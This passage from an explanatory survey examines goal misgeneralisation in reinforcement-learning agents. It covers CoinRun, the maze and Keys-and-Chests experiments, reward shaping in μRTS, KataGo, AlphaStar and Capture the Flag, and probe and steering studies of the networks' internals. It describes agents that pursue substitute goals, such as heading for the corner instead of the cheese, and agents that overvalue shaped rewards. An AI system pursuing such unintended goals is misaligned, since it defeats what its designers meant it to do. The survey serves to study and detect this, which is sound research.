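| End | Keeps collecting coins | Stops collecting coins |
| Reflex | Keeps collecting coins | Keeps collecting coins |

In principle, this separates all three explanations, but the devaluation phase is itself training, and it changes weights that the network also uses to find coins. A copy may collect fewer coins afterwards simply because the extra training disrupted it. To check for this, the investigator needs another copy that goes through the same number of training steps with a working kiosk and no penalty. Continuing to collect coins is also weaker evidence than stopping, because an agent that wants coins might keep collecting them if it didn't connect the coins someone handed to it with the ones on the floor.

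### Agents that pursue the wrong goal competently

The best-known tests of this general kind come from work on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first demonstrations in agents with deep neural networks. The agents played Procgen, a set of arcade-like games with automatically generated levels, and each typically trained on 100,000 levels.

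In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

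An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so they also measured how often an agent collected an invisible coin. Even the agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level missed a visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one, so the coin had some influence on them.

The agents' behaviour could be described as either "move right" or "go to the wall". To distinguish the two, the researchers built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The critic's estimates, however, were highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. Across 950 images from various stages of levels, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and the critic had learnt different substitutes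 for the coin, although the two share most of their visual processing.

This result calls for some caution because the agent had never been beyond the wall in training, and nothing had constrained the critic's estimates there. Still, a critic's high value for an event doesn't show that the policy pursues it, and this mismatch can arise without any shaping.

In the first of two maze games, a mouse learnt to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the position of the cheese during training helped, but the mouse continued to rely on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. In the second game, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases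 where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

The last experiment, Keys and Chests, is the closest to the coin game. The agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Occasionally, it even began trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the episode.

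The inventory display is an accidental version of the painted coin test. The agent already had the keys shown there, so an agent that wanted to possess keys and understood the display had no reason to go to it. Going there suggests a reaction to the sight of keys, but an agent that wanted keys and mistook the display for part of the maze would have done the same. We therefore can't tell from this episode whether the agent wanted keys as an end or moved toward them by reflex.

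None of these experiments involves shaping. In CoinRun and the mazes, the agent learns to pursue something that merely coincided with the rewarded object in training, such as a direction or a colour. Keys are a means to opening chests, but the agent got no reward for picking them up. That experiment shows that an agent can learn to pursue a means beyond its usefulness even when only the end earns reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the agent encountered keys more often than it opened chests. A shaping reward for keys would add a direct reason to pursue them and would probably strengthen the effect, but the experiment does not measure this.

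Unlike a mouse that walks to an empty corner and gets no reward, the Atari agent that Marklund and colleagues describe was collecting what its training rewarded when it stayed on the top rung of a ladder.

### How many unusual levels training needs

In CoinRun, 2 per cent of levels was enough to fix the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested smaller proportions and other games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy can be optimal for the substitute goal but not for the true goal.

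Training may not correct a wrong goal if distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average shortfall is at most α. If only 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing and training stops at a policy within 0.01 of the best possible average return, that policy can have the wrong goal entirely. The theorem shows that this can happen, but whether it does depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

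In practice, when the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training. The figure was similar for a version of Keys and Chests, where ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests and distinguishing ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. In a third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the agent could mistake the dish for the goal, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

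Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents on levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that walks to an empty corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so this method selects the levels that correct it. Their most flexible version, using exact calculations of the best possible return, produced correct behaviour in all three games at every non-zero proportion tested, down to 0.001 per cent. When the same method had to estimate the best return from past play, it did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests, because good returns on the unusual levels were too rare to give accurate estimates.

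They also tested one agent from each training set-up in a maze with fixed walls, moving the cheese around 122 positions. Agents whose training had included more distinguishing levels or used more advanced methods reached the cheese in more of the positions. "It wants the corner" and "it wants the cheese" described the two ends of a range, and agents in between pursued the cheese in some positions but not in others.

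The method can fail for shaped agents because it works only if the reward in distinguishing levels favours the true goal. In the coin game, the natural distinguishing levels have a useless coin near the route, and the bonus for collecting it can outweigh the delay, as in the earlier two-step detour. Adding more of these levels while keeping the bonus would teach the agent to fetch useless coins more reliably. To teach it to ignore them, the designer would also have to remove or repair the bonus.

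### Finding out what the agent prefers

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found it misleading to say that the agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line cared more about colour than shape. A computer image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent trained to reach a yellow line could therefore learn to detect it in either the red or the green channel. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many of the agents chose the line.

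An observer would have said that some of these agents valued yellow and others valued lines, though most of the difference seems to come from the channel each happened to use. An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in its choices between the gem and the red line. One agent preferred both lines to the gem, so shape may have mattered to it.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. A test on one network therefore supports a claim about that network, but a claim about what a training reward generally produces requires several training runs.

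Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, carried out such tests on a large scale. Their agents learnt to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Some then had a second stage of training with a different object. Afterwards, each agent faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, a hundred times per pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first. This is a trade test between two objects that the agent never had to choose between in training.

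If an agent has stable preferences, we should be able to score each object and predict the agent's choices from the differences between scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For the 108 agents that had trained without a second object in the maze, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Training had not required this consistency. But it doesn't show that the agents wanted the objects as ends, because a reflex that responds more strongly to some shapes than others would also produce consistent choices.

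What the agents learnt to seek in the first stage still influenced them after the second, even when the second object shared no feature with the first. When the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learnt to value the new shape less than they otherwise would have. If the same holds for shaped agents, a designer who gives a bonus for coins early in training and later withdraws it may end up with an agent that still seeks coins. Brown and Young did not test this, since their first-stage reward was for the whole task at that stage, not a bonus added to it. They also used only one network design, one learning algorithm and one random seed per training sequence. Given the results on seeds, some of the individual preferences may not recur.

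### Wrong goal or lack of skill?

An agent may act oddly in a new kind of level because it doesn't understand the level. In the first coin test, for instance, the agent has never seen an open exit. If it values only leaving but doesn't recognise the opening as a way out, it will fetch the coin, just as it did in training.

This possibility can make a detour much weaker evidence against the means explanation. Suppose an agent of this kind has an even chance of failing to recognise the open exit, and that if it fails, it fetches the coin with probability 0.95. Under the means explanation, the probability of a detour is now 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.5. After one detour, the means explanation still has a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.03 in the original calculation. Running more levels wouldn't help, because an agent that doesn't recognise the exit in one level probably won't recognise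 it in the next.

A control level with an open exit and no coin solves this problem. If the agent walks straight out, it can recognise and use an open exit, and the original probabilities are reasonable again. The second test needs a similar control, with the exit at the end of the unfamiliar route, to show that the agent can navigate that route. The earlier agent with three learnt responses would fail the open-exit control because it walks to the door only when it holds a key. Its detour for a coin would therefore not be evidence that it wanted the coin.

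Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an *ability*, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a *disposition*, what it does when its abilities are intact. A claim about goals is a claim about disposition, so ability has to be measured separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured preference by the share of choices and ability by episode length, and plotted the two separately for every agent. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random agent took about 96. Some agents that faced a blue line kept their measured preferences but took far longer to reach anything, so their choices mean little.

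They also found a flaw in the original test of whether agents prefer the line or the gem. The game shrinks each picture before passing it to the network, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. An agent may therefore have walked to the gem only because it couldn't see the line, which would not show a preference. In the simplified maze, where both objects were always visible to the network, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the original finding held.

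Keys and Chests withstands the objection better, because a merely confused agent would not be expected to gather every key efficiently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this directly in their versions of the games. Their failing agents scored well on ordinary levels. On levels that distinguish the two goals, they scored well on the substitute goal but not on the intended task.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal criterion for comparing two families of explanation for a recorded path. In the first, an "agent" takes the shortest route to some particular square, with occasional random errors. In the second, a "device" follows a fixed rule that depends only on what is in the cell directly in front of it. The criterion is which family makes the path more probable, averaged over all its members.

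They tested the criterion on rule-generated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. Paths that moved at random until they hit a memorised route had a probability of about 0.07. The criterion distinguished a wrong goal from a lost skill, at least in a grid small enough for the calculation. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for the possible goals.

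The criterion also depends on how little the devices can see. A coin-game agent that reflexively takes the shortest route to any coin in view would look like an agent that wants coins, because no rule about the next cell could produce such a path. An agent that passes this check is therefore competent, but it could still be acting on reflex. Ruling that out requires a test like the coin behind the window, or evidence from inside the network.

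## Comparing agents trained on different rewards

Tests in new levels show how a trained network behaves, but not whether the shaping reward caused that behavior. The agents in Keys and Chests gathered useless keys although they had never been rewarded for collecting keys. To find out what a shaping reward contributed, an investigator must train the agent again on a different reward and compare the results.

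### Retraining as an experiment

The experiment keeps the network design, the learning algorithm, the levels and the amount of training the same, and changes only the shaping. In the coin game, there are four obvious ways to change the coin bonus:

| Change to the bonus | What the comparison isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the start | Its whole effect, including help in finding the exit | The new agent may never learn the task |
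| Fade it out during training | What remains once coins earn nothing | The result depends on the schedule and on how often spare coins appear afterwards |
| Make it larger or smaller | Whether behaviour follows the size of the incentive | It takes many training runs |
| Replace it with a policy-preserving version | The changed incentive, since both agents get early feedback | The new version also changes when the feedback arrives |

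Changing the size of the bonus gives the most precise prediction. Without the bonus, fetching the spare coin two steps off the route lowers the return by 0.032. The agent picks up the coin at step 12, so the detour raises the total return only if the bonus is above 0.032 / 0.99¹² ≈ 0.036. Agents trained with a bonus of 0.05 should fetch the coin, and agents trained with 0.02 should leave it. Such a threshold would show that behaviour follows the incentive, but either a desire for coins or a coin reflex could produce it.

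Retraining without the bonus has the same limit. If the new agents ignore spare coins, the bonus probably caused the old agent's detours, but not necessarily by making it want coins. A claim about the original network still needs the tests in the previous section, ideally run on both the old and new agents.

Each version of the reward also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose four agents are trained with the bonus and four without, and four of the eight fetch useless coins. If the bonus made no difference, three or more of those four would still be in the bonus group 24 per cent of the time (17 times in 70), so a three-to-one split is weak evidence that the bonus matters. With ten agents in each group, if ten of the twenty fetched useless coins, eight or more of those ten would be in the bonus group by chance about 1 per cent of the time.

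Even with enough seeds, the agent trained without shaping may be less skilled than the shaped one. Under the earlier assumptions, 100,000 episodes of random wandering would include about 5,000 coin pickups but only 12 or 13 exits. An agent that has learnt from so few successes may ignore a spare coin because it is bad at collecting coins. A fairer comparison would use an earlier copy of the shaped agent that leaves the maze as often as the unshaped one, and would include control levels in which the coin is needed. In large games, these extra runs take a lot of compute and developers seldom do many, though OpenAI did train a version of OpenAI Five without shaping.

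The two agents may also meet different situations. If the unshaped agent prefers a route with fewer coins, it will collect fewer per episode even if it reacts to a nearby coin the same way the shaped agent does. Starting both agents from the same positions removes this difference. Where two routes are equally short, an agent's choice between them may depend only on the random seed.

### The same reward, different agents

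μRTS is a small real-time strategy game in which workers harvest resources, buildings produce units, and units fight. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, trained agents to play it with a shaped reward whose weights they picked by hand, with very little tuning:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Win / draw / loss | +10 / 0 / −10 |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 |
| Harvesting a resource | +1 |
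| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Issuing a valid attack | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |

They note that an agent can earn more shaped reward from other good behaviour than from winning the game, and that the same was true of OpenAI Five, which had a similar reward. For example, three combat units earn 12, while a win earns 10. With their discount factor of 0.99, a win 100 steps away is worth only 3.7, less than the 4 earned by producing one combat unit now. An agent that could finish the game may therefore earn more by producing units for a while first, as long as this doesn't put the win at risk.

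Huang and colleagues trained four seeds of each version of their agent. The seeds usually ended up with nearly the same shaped return, but their win records could differ drastically. Turning a loss into a win adds 20 to the shaped return, so the agents that lost more must either have made up those points with units, attacks and resources, or have earned so much from these that 20 points were a small part of the total. The shaped return was a poor guide to which agents won.

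Huang and colleagues describe this as agents overfitting to the shaped reward. The losing agents may have valued units over victory, or they may have tried to win and lacked the skill to finish the game. One could test this by placing them in a position where a single attack ends the game. For their evaluation, Huang and colleagues chose the seed with the best win record, so their best agent, which won 91 per cent of its games against a pool of 13 bots, was a product of both the shaped reward and selection for winning.

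Huang and colleagues also compared two ways for the network to issue orders under the same reward. In one, it picks units one at a time and gives each an order. In the other, called Gridnet, it issues an order for every square of the map at once. The Gridnet agents built more barracks and produced more combat units. They also harvested resources more effectively by using three workers, which the researchers had not seen any existing bot do. They earned much more shaped reward than the other agents but won about as often. An observer might have concluded that the Gridnet agents cared more about resources. The researchers suspect that the difference arose because one method credits rewards to the orders of individual units and the other credits them to all the orders together.

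The best agent had most trouble with a bot called Droplet, which usually destroyed its first barracks. The agent would then keep trying to rebuild it until it ran out of resources. It may have come to value barracks because they produce the combat units that earn 4 each. But it also had little practice at recovering from the loss, since other bots rarely destroyed its first barracks. Huang and colleagues want to include bots like Droplet in future training. If the agent then stopped this repeated rebuilding while the reward stayed the same, lack of practice would be the better explanation.

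### Rewards for novelty

Some shaping rewards have nothing to do with the task and only encourage the agent to explore. Researchers call them *intrinsic motivation*, although the designer adds them to the reward like any other bonus. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them in small grid mazes. State Count gives a reward of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state. Max Entropy rewards the agent for keeping its choice of action uncertain. The third, a curiosity bonus, rewards the agent when a learnt model fails to predict what happens next.

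They trained agents with no novelty reward, with each of the three novelty rewards, and with each of those after a correction called Generalized Reward Matching, which in theory leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They ran each combination ten times per maze. To compare two agents, they recorded how much time each spent on every square over 5,000 steps and added up the differences. This sum, the *policy divergence*, runs from 0 for identical patterns to 2 for agents that share no squares. The table gives the average divergence from the agents without a novelty reward, first without the correction and then with it.

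| Novelty reward | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Count | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| Max Entropy | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

If novelty rewards changed behaviour only by changing the best policy, the correction should bring the agents back towards the baseline. It did so in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. One reason is that the baseline was often not very good. In the empty room, the fastest route runs along the top wall and then down the side, but the baseline agent sometimes took slower ones. The corrected Max Entropy agent learnt the fastest route, and its divergence from the baseline was still 0.78. The baseline also failed to learn the task in two of ten runs in the key-and-door maze and two of ten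 with the red and blue doors.

Training was also short. The settings listed by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues come to about 2 million steps, although their paper gives larger totals elsewhere. The study they built on used 40 million. The guarantee applies to the best policy, which many of these agents had not reached.

Their table doesn't compare two baseline agents trained with different seeds, so we can't tell how much divergence to expect when the reward doesn't change. The correction was also not always the only change, because they tuned the weight of each novelty reward separately. In the four-room maze, State Count had a weight of 1 without the correction but 0.05 with it.

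In the four-room maze, five of the six kinds of novelty-rewarded agent earned less task reward than the baseline, and most spent more time searching inside rooms. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues interpret this as the novelty reward distracting the agents from the goal. That is plausible, but an agent that was trying to reach the goal and searched badly would show a similar pattern. The agents had to search because the goal moved from level to level and they saw only nearby squares.

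Novelty rewards helped in other mazes. In a larger key-and-door maze, the baseline agent never learnt the task, while agents trained with State Count succeeded in four of ten runs without the correction and in six with it. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that novelty rewards mostly brought policies closer to the ideal. But we can't tell how the novelty reward affected an agent's goals in the larger maze by comparing it with the baseline, because the baseline agent never became competent there.

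### Points in Go

Two Go programs provide an unplanned comparison. In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, and the margin doesn't matter. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was rewarded only for winning, and became known for giving up points late in games it was winning. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source program whose objective, unlike that of most other Go programs, also includes the score.

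Adding a small bonus for each point to the reward can change which move a program chooses. Suppose one move wins 99 per cent of the time, by 10 points on average, and a second wins 99.1 per cent of the time, by 1 point. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the moves are worth 0.980 and 0.982, so a program that maximises only this value chooses the second, giving up nine points on average to raise its chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points. If every point is worth an extra 0.001, the moves are worth 0.990 and 0.983, and the program chooses the first.

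AlphaGo's endgame resembles the test with the open exit. A player needs points to win, but once the win is secure, more points are useless, like the coin when the exit is open. A program that valued points for their own sake would have kept them, so the points AlphaGo gave up are good evidence that it did not value them this way. They are weaker evidence that AlphaGo deliberately gave up points to make its win safer. When every reasonable move wins, training on wins alone barely trains a network to favor one move over another, so we would expect careless moves.

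The contrast with KataGo doesn't show that a reward for points made a network want them, because the two programs differ in many other ways. For example, AlphaGo's network began by imitating human games, whereas KataGo started from random play. Both programs also search through possible moves during a game, and KataGo's search favours moves with higher predicted utility. If that utility includes the score, the program will protect its points even if the network merely forecasts the score accurately. The preference may therefore lie in the hand-written utility formula rather than in the network, as with the modified Stockfish.

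KataGo's network predicts the winner and the score separately, so one could keep the network and drop the score term from the search. If the program then started giving points away, the search formula would explain most of the difference. If it still protected them, training had probably built a preference for points into the moves the network suggests.

KataGo also learns from the score in a way that involves no reward. During training, the network predicts the final margin and which player will own each point of the board. Wu explains that after a loss, a network trained only on the result gets no direct information about which part of the board it misjudged, while one that also predicts ownership gets its largest corrections in the area it got wrong. In his experiments, these extra predictions made learning more efficient. Like shaping, they address the credit assignment problem, but they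 do so without adding any reward. Because of them, a network can contain a detailed estimate of the score whether or not the program pursues points.

### AlphaStar's human openings

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent mentioned earlier as a possible example of instrumental convergence, received no reward for gathering resources. Its task reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues added pseudo-rewards for following human strategies. They chose a human game at random and rewarded the agent for matching the player's *build order* (the first 20 buildings and units) and the overall list of what the player had built. Each of these rewards was active a quarter of the time and had its own value function.

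These rewards don't settle the question of convergence. AlphaStar's gathering is poor evidence that an agent trained only to win would learn to gather resources, because AlphaStar didn't have to discover what resources are for. It began as a network trained to imitate 971,000 human games, in which people gather resources, and it was penalized throughout training when its choices differed from that network's. Following a human build order also requires resources.

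To measure how much the human data mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. The ratings start from 0, which is the rating of a bot that never acts.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
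| The same, with human strategies as input and pseudo-rewards | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data would be the most useful one to examine for convergence, but it hardly learnt to play. It was weaker than the game's own Very Easy bot, which had a rating of 418. The last step in the table adds 140 points, enough to win roughly seven games in ten against the previous version. But that step both gave the network the human strategy as an input and rewarded it for following that strategy, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the pseudo-rewards. The table also measures only playing strength. An agent could become stronger by using human openings and still drop them whenever they stopped helping it win.

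The input makes a better test possible. In some training games the network received a human strategy to follow, and in others it received none. Vinyals and colleagues used the second mode when AlphaStar played people online. An investigator could run the same network in both modes from the same position, using a human strategy that is bad against the current opponent. An agent that follows the strategy when told to, and avoids it otherwise, has learnt to follow instructions rather than to prefer that strategy in general. The coin game could have a lamp that is lit only when coins earn a bonus, so that the designer could switch it off after training. Even with no strategy given, AlphaStar's play would still show human influence, because of the imitation and the penalty.

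### Rewards selected for winning

Two teams in Capture the Flag try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) first rewarded an agent only for the result of the match, and it learnt nothing. An agent trained on the game's default points, such as 6 for capturing the flag and 1 for picking it up, did learn, but its performance levelled off below that of strong human players.

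Sparse reward may not be the only reason for the first failure. The agents took 15 steps per second, and the paper lists a discount factor of 0.99, so a win one minute away is weighted by 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001. If the agent trained on results used this discount factor, winning had almost no weight until the last seconds of the game. A comparison of agents trained with and without shaping can therefore depend heavily on the discount factor, even though it looks unrelated to the reward.

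Jaderberg and colleagues then let the reward weights evolve. Each of 30 agents had its own weights for 13 events, including picking up the flag, tagging an opponent and seeing the other team score. Each agent learned from these weighted events by reinforcement learning. From time to time, the system compared two agents' chances of winning, and a clearly weaker agent received a copy of the stronger one's network and reward weights. Each copied reward weight then had a 5 per cent chance of going up or down by a fifth.

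Winning the match is not one of the 13 events. It affected these agents only by determining which were copied, much as genetic fitness did in Turner's comparison with human evolution. The designers also set the sign of each weight at the start, positive for the agent's own captures and negative for the opponents'. Changes of a fifth can't reverse a sign, so selection could adjust how much each event counted but not whether it counted as good or bad.

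One fairly clean test of the evolved rewards compared two kinds of agent that had the same network design and both trained in a population. In a version of the game without opponents, agents trained on the game's default points scored 14 flags per match, and those trained on evolved weights scored 23. Adding a second, slower memory to the network raised the score from 23 to 37, a larger gain than the one from changing the reward. The number of flags depends on skill at least as much as on any desire for them, so the higher score with evolved weights may not mean that those agents were keener on flags.

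Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for captures by opponents doubled. Towards the end, the agents also spent more time defending their own base, which Jaderberg and colleagues connect with the larger penalty. The penalty may have caused the defending, but an agent passed on its network and its reward weights together, so a weight could have spread because it belonged to an agent that won for other reasons. To test the weights' effect, one could train new agents from scratch with the early weights and with the late weights, both held fixed, and compare how much they defend.

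These agents also come closer than most to meeting the conditions for learning to pursue reward itself, because the network receives its previous reward as an input and the rewards varied over training. But the reward weights changed by only a fifth at a time, with at least 1,000 games between changes, so an agent had little to gain from adjusting to its rewards within a game. One could check this without retraining by freezing the network, feeding it false reward readings and seeing whether it still goes for the flag.

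## Looking for goals inside the network

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can examine its workings as well as its behaviour. The best evidence that an agent pursues the task outcome would be a representation of that outcome in the network (being out of the maze, for example), a plan that leads to it, and a change in the agent's behaviour when someone alters either the representation or the plan. Researchers have found some of this evidence in a few small agents.

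### Why the critic doesn't settle the matter

The critic's output is called a value, but it learns to predict the shaped reward that follows from the agent's own moves. Suppose the agent is one step from the coin and the exit is 15 steps beyond it. The expected return is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.99¹⁶ = 0.95. It falls to 0.86 just after the pickup, because the agent has already received the bonus. Under the task reward alone, it would rise from 0.85 to 0.86.

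A well-trained critic's estimates therefore peak just before the agent reaches the coin. The peak would be the same size whether the agent wants the coin as a means, wants it as an end, or collects it by reflex, because the agent makes the same moves and receives the same rewards in all three cases.

The critic is slightly more informative about spare coins, because an accurate estimate includes the bonus for a spare coin only if the agent usually goes on to collect it. But one can learn whether it does by watching the agent, and the estimate would be the same if the agent collected coins by reflex. The estimate may also be wrong in unfamiliar levels, as in CoinRun, where the policy and the critic had learnt different substitutes for the coin.

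One could also delete the critic from a standard actor-critic agent after training, and the agent would play exactly as before. Programs such as AlphaZero are exceptions because they use value estimates to search through moves during play.

### Probes and steering

As a network processes an observation, each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. It gives each possible answer k a score,

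score(k) = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learnt weights. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. If a probe can predict from the activations which way the agent will turn ten steps later, that information is present in the network in a form that is easy to read out.

The network may still not use the information that a probe finds in it. A probe might predict very accurately whether the agent will soon pick up a coin because the coin is on the screen and the agent nearly always takes coins. A second probe, trained on the raw screen, would then do about as well. The first probe is evidence that the network has computed something further only if it does better than the second. The same caution applies to the predictors that OpenAI trained on OpenAI Five's internal state, which the next section describes.

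*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how much of a probe's success can come from the input. It studies a language model that reasons in writing before deciding whether to intervene in a situation. Probes could identify the type of situation well before the reasoning began, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored only about 0.29. The paper attributes this early success mainly to the model's understanding of what it had read.

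A similar doubt applies to the language model that sometimes picked up useless keys in a grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that probes recovered a rough map from its activations, including the goal's position, and plans several moves long. After the model had reasoned in writing, the activations held less information about the map and more about the next move. The prompt contained the whole grid, so finding the goal's position in the activations is weak evidence that the model was aiming for it. The plans are better evidence, but a model that represents the goal can still be drawn to a key it doesn't need.

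*Steering* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations while the network runs and watch what the agent does. One simple method adds the probe's weights w_k for some answer k to the activations g, giving g + w_k. If the agent then acts as though k were true, the network probably uses that information. A random change of the same size serves as a control, since any large change may disrupt the agent's play.

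### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, in this case with the cheese in a five-by-five region in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, this mouse sometimes headed for the corner and sometimes went to the cheese.

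The researchers first looked for a pattern in the mouse's choices in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after they controlled for walking distance. Walls make straight-line distance a poor measure of how far the mouse must walk, so this suggests that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the pursuit.

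One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. Eleven of these channels were active where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in those eleven with ones from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

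Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. The method didn't work for every location, and it worked less well far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

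This is good evidence that the network uses these channels to locate cheese. But the edit changes where the network represents the cheese, much as moving the cheese on the screen would, and the mouse would follow that change whether it wanted cheese or only had a reflex to approach it.

Another experiment has the same limitation. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding it did not make the mouse more likely to head for the cheese. If the vector represented how much the mouse wanted cheese, one might expect adding it to have some effect.

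### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Several studies examine a kind of network called DRC, which goes through several rounds of computation before each move. Its training is model-free, and it has no built-in planner.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such a network had learnt to plan. For each square of the board, their probes predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and which way it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes became more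 accurate, as one would expect if the network was still planning.

They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To steer it onto the long one, they added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The route was the agent's own path in some levels and the path of a box in others. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route, with random vectors as the control.

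| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe / random | Box's path: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 / 33.7 | 56.2 / 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 / 29.8 | 72.7 / 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 / 27.8 | 80.6 / 4.1 |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, though results varied widely between them. A success rate of 56 per cent in the first layer is therefore less impressive than it would seem without this control.

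In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to a DRC network with 1.29 million weights, using difficult levels from a standard collection. They measured each probe's accuracy by its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. They also measured how often editing the activations changed the agent's action as intended.

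| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

One could decode the next box from the network fairly well, but editing that representation rarely changed what the agent did. Someone who had only decoded the representation might have called it the agent's current goal.

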